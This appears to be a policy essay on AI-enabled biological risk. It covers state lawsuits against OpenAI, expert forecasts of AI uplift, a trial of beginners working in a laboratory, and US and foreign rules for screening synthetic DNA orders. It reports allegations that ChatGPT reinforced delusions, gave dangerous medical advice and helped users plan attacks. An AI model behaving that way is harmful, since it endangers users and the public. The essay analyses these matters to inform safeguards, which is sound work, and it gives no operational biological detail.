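On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, claiming that the company hid serious risks and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

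OpenAI responds that it has built protections many rival products lack. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may have occurred before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current product is any safer.

These are mainly consumer protection cases. A state could probably win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without showing that any answer gave a killer an ability he lacked. A victory would therefore be weak evidence of uplift, and even weaker evidence of uplift in virology or chemistry. It could still affect access to science if OpenAI responded by refusing more medical questions, which people ask far more often than questions about pathogens.

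### Why the records mislead

Case records can understate how useful refusals are. If a filter deters someone from an attack, the developer sees only a blocked question that looks like thousands of harmless ones.

The records can also exaggerate the danger. After a shooting, the police search the attacker's devices and find any chatbot conversations, but nobody examines the devices of people who asked similar questions and hurt no one. Chatbots are so common that some killers will have used one whether or not it helped, just as most will have used a search engine.

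Companies also choose which cases of misuse to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical, and these cases support the verified-access schemes and regional limits it already had. But a company facing lawsuits has an incentive to say little about answers its filters should have stopped.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people is either 0.3% or 1.5%. Roughly four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared, and the chance of no such epidemic in four years is 98.8% at the lower figure and 94.1% at the higher. About 250 years without such an epidemic would be needed to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Yet the higher figure implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

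### What experts forecast

Those two percentages come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done well in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had gained various abilities. The median expert said 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

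Most participants thought AI would not do that until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

Experts in the study also estimated how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if closed models also had strong protection against jailbreaks and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the two measures would save at least 850 lives a year on average.

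However, the first measure included a requirement that frontier models be closed, so the 0.4% estimate applies to a world without open-weight models of similar ability. It is also an estimate for both measures together. Protection against jailbreaks makes refusals harder to evade but doesn't require a developer to refuse more questions. The forecast therefore supports enforcing a narrow filter well, but gives no particular support to a broad one.

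*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a model instead of asking for a single number. The model starts with how many people have the relevant training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five. Righetti guesses that about one in three million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year.

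If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning, Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000. The laboratory trial of beginners found no gain of that size, so this scenario does not describe the models of 2025.

### How the forecasts fared

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people before Active Site released the results of that trial, which allowed a rare check on their forecasts. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists did worst, expecting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but knowing the laboratory work did not seem to help people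 predict how beginners would do.

Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a regulator can't correct for them by raising or lowering every estimate.

After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again: 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change seems reasonable after a single trial of beginners, and the trial may have understated what AI can do. The trial's co-author notes in the piece for METR that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model, although a picture might have helped explain a failed experiment.

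| Forecast | Event | Starting estimate | Estimate if AI gives much more help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus |
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey before the trial | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.3% if half of the trial's participants finished the core tasks |
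| Righetti | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's eleven reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The closeness of the medians is only limited evidence that they are accurate. In the survey before the trial, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Many of the respondents also work in the same small field and read the same studies. The forecasts also cover different events, since the survey before the trial counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

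The second survey also took place after o3 had passed the virology test, yet its median was still 0.3%, lower than the 1.5% that the earlier experts had linked to that result. The respondents and wording differed, but people may also react more strongly to an ability they are asked to imagine than to the same ability once it exists.

Older forecasts are hard to score. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2007. If those count, such an attack did happen, but it was nothing like the catastrophe most people would picture.

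### Screening DNA orders

The experts' second safeguard restricts materials instead of answers. Biologists usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening can stop someone who knows how to build a virus from getting the DNA to do it, wherever the knowledge came from, so it works equally well against users of open-weight models.

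On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy to replace a 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software tested by NIST, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the laboratory, must block jobs that the software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

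Its largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Someone planning an attack alone is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers may choose to screen all customers, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty, and in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies benefit from screening that other companies have to carry out, but leading American DNA manufacturers also signed.

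*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes specialists who welcome the US policy on synthetic DNA but point to other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks some of its wording is too vague to stop a determined buyer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. NIST also has much to do in little time, without secure funding.

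ARI (2026) reports that the European Commission also put screening into a biotechnology bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain and New Zealand. Hopkins expects American rules to spread partly because foreign suppliers want American customers.

Screening software also has to detect dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned to have unfamiliar sequences. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four programs that their makers had updated for this problem. Two reliably detected even short fragments, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still calls for new methods, because AI design tools will also improve.

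*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screen, 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers face little cost or delay. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so meeting these goals would still leave a gap. The authors therefore also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are careless.

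Screening does nothing about computer attacks and little about chemical weapons. It would hardly have affected the virologists in Anthropic's cases, since some already had, or probably had, the live viruses. It is most useful against someone with basic training and no access to a specialised laboratory, the person described in the developers' lower thresholds.

For that person, screening and refusals can reinforce each other. If each independently stopped half of all attempts, together they would stop three quarters. But Righetti warns that AI could help people evade screening, and a permissive model would then weaken both barriers. A developer can prevent much of this by refusing to help anyone disguise an order, which an honest biologist would almost never need.
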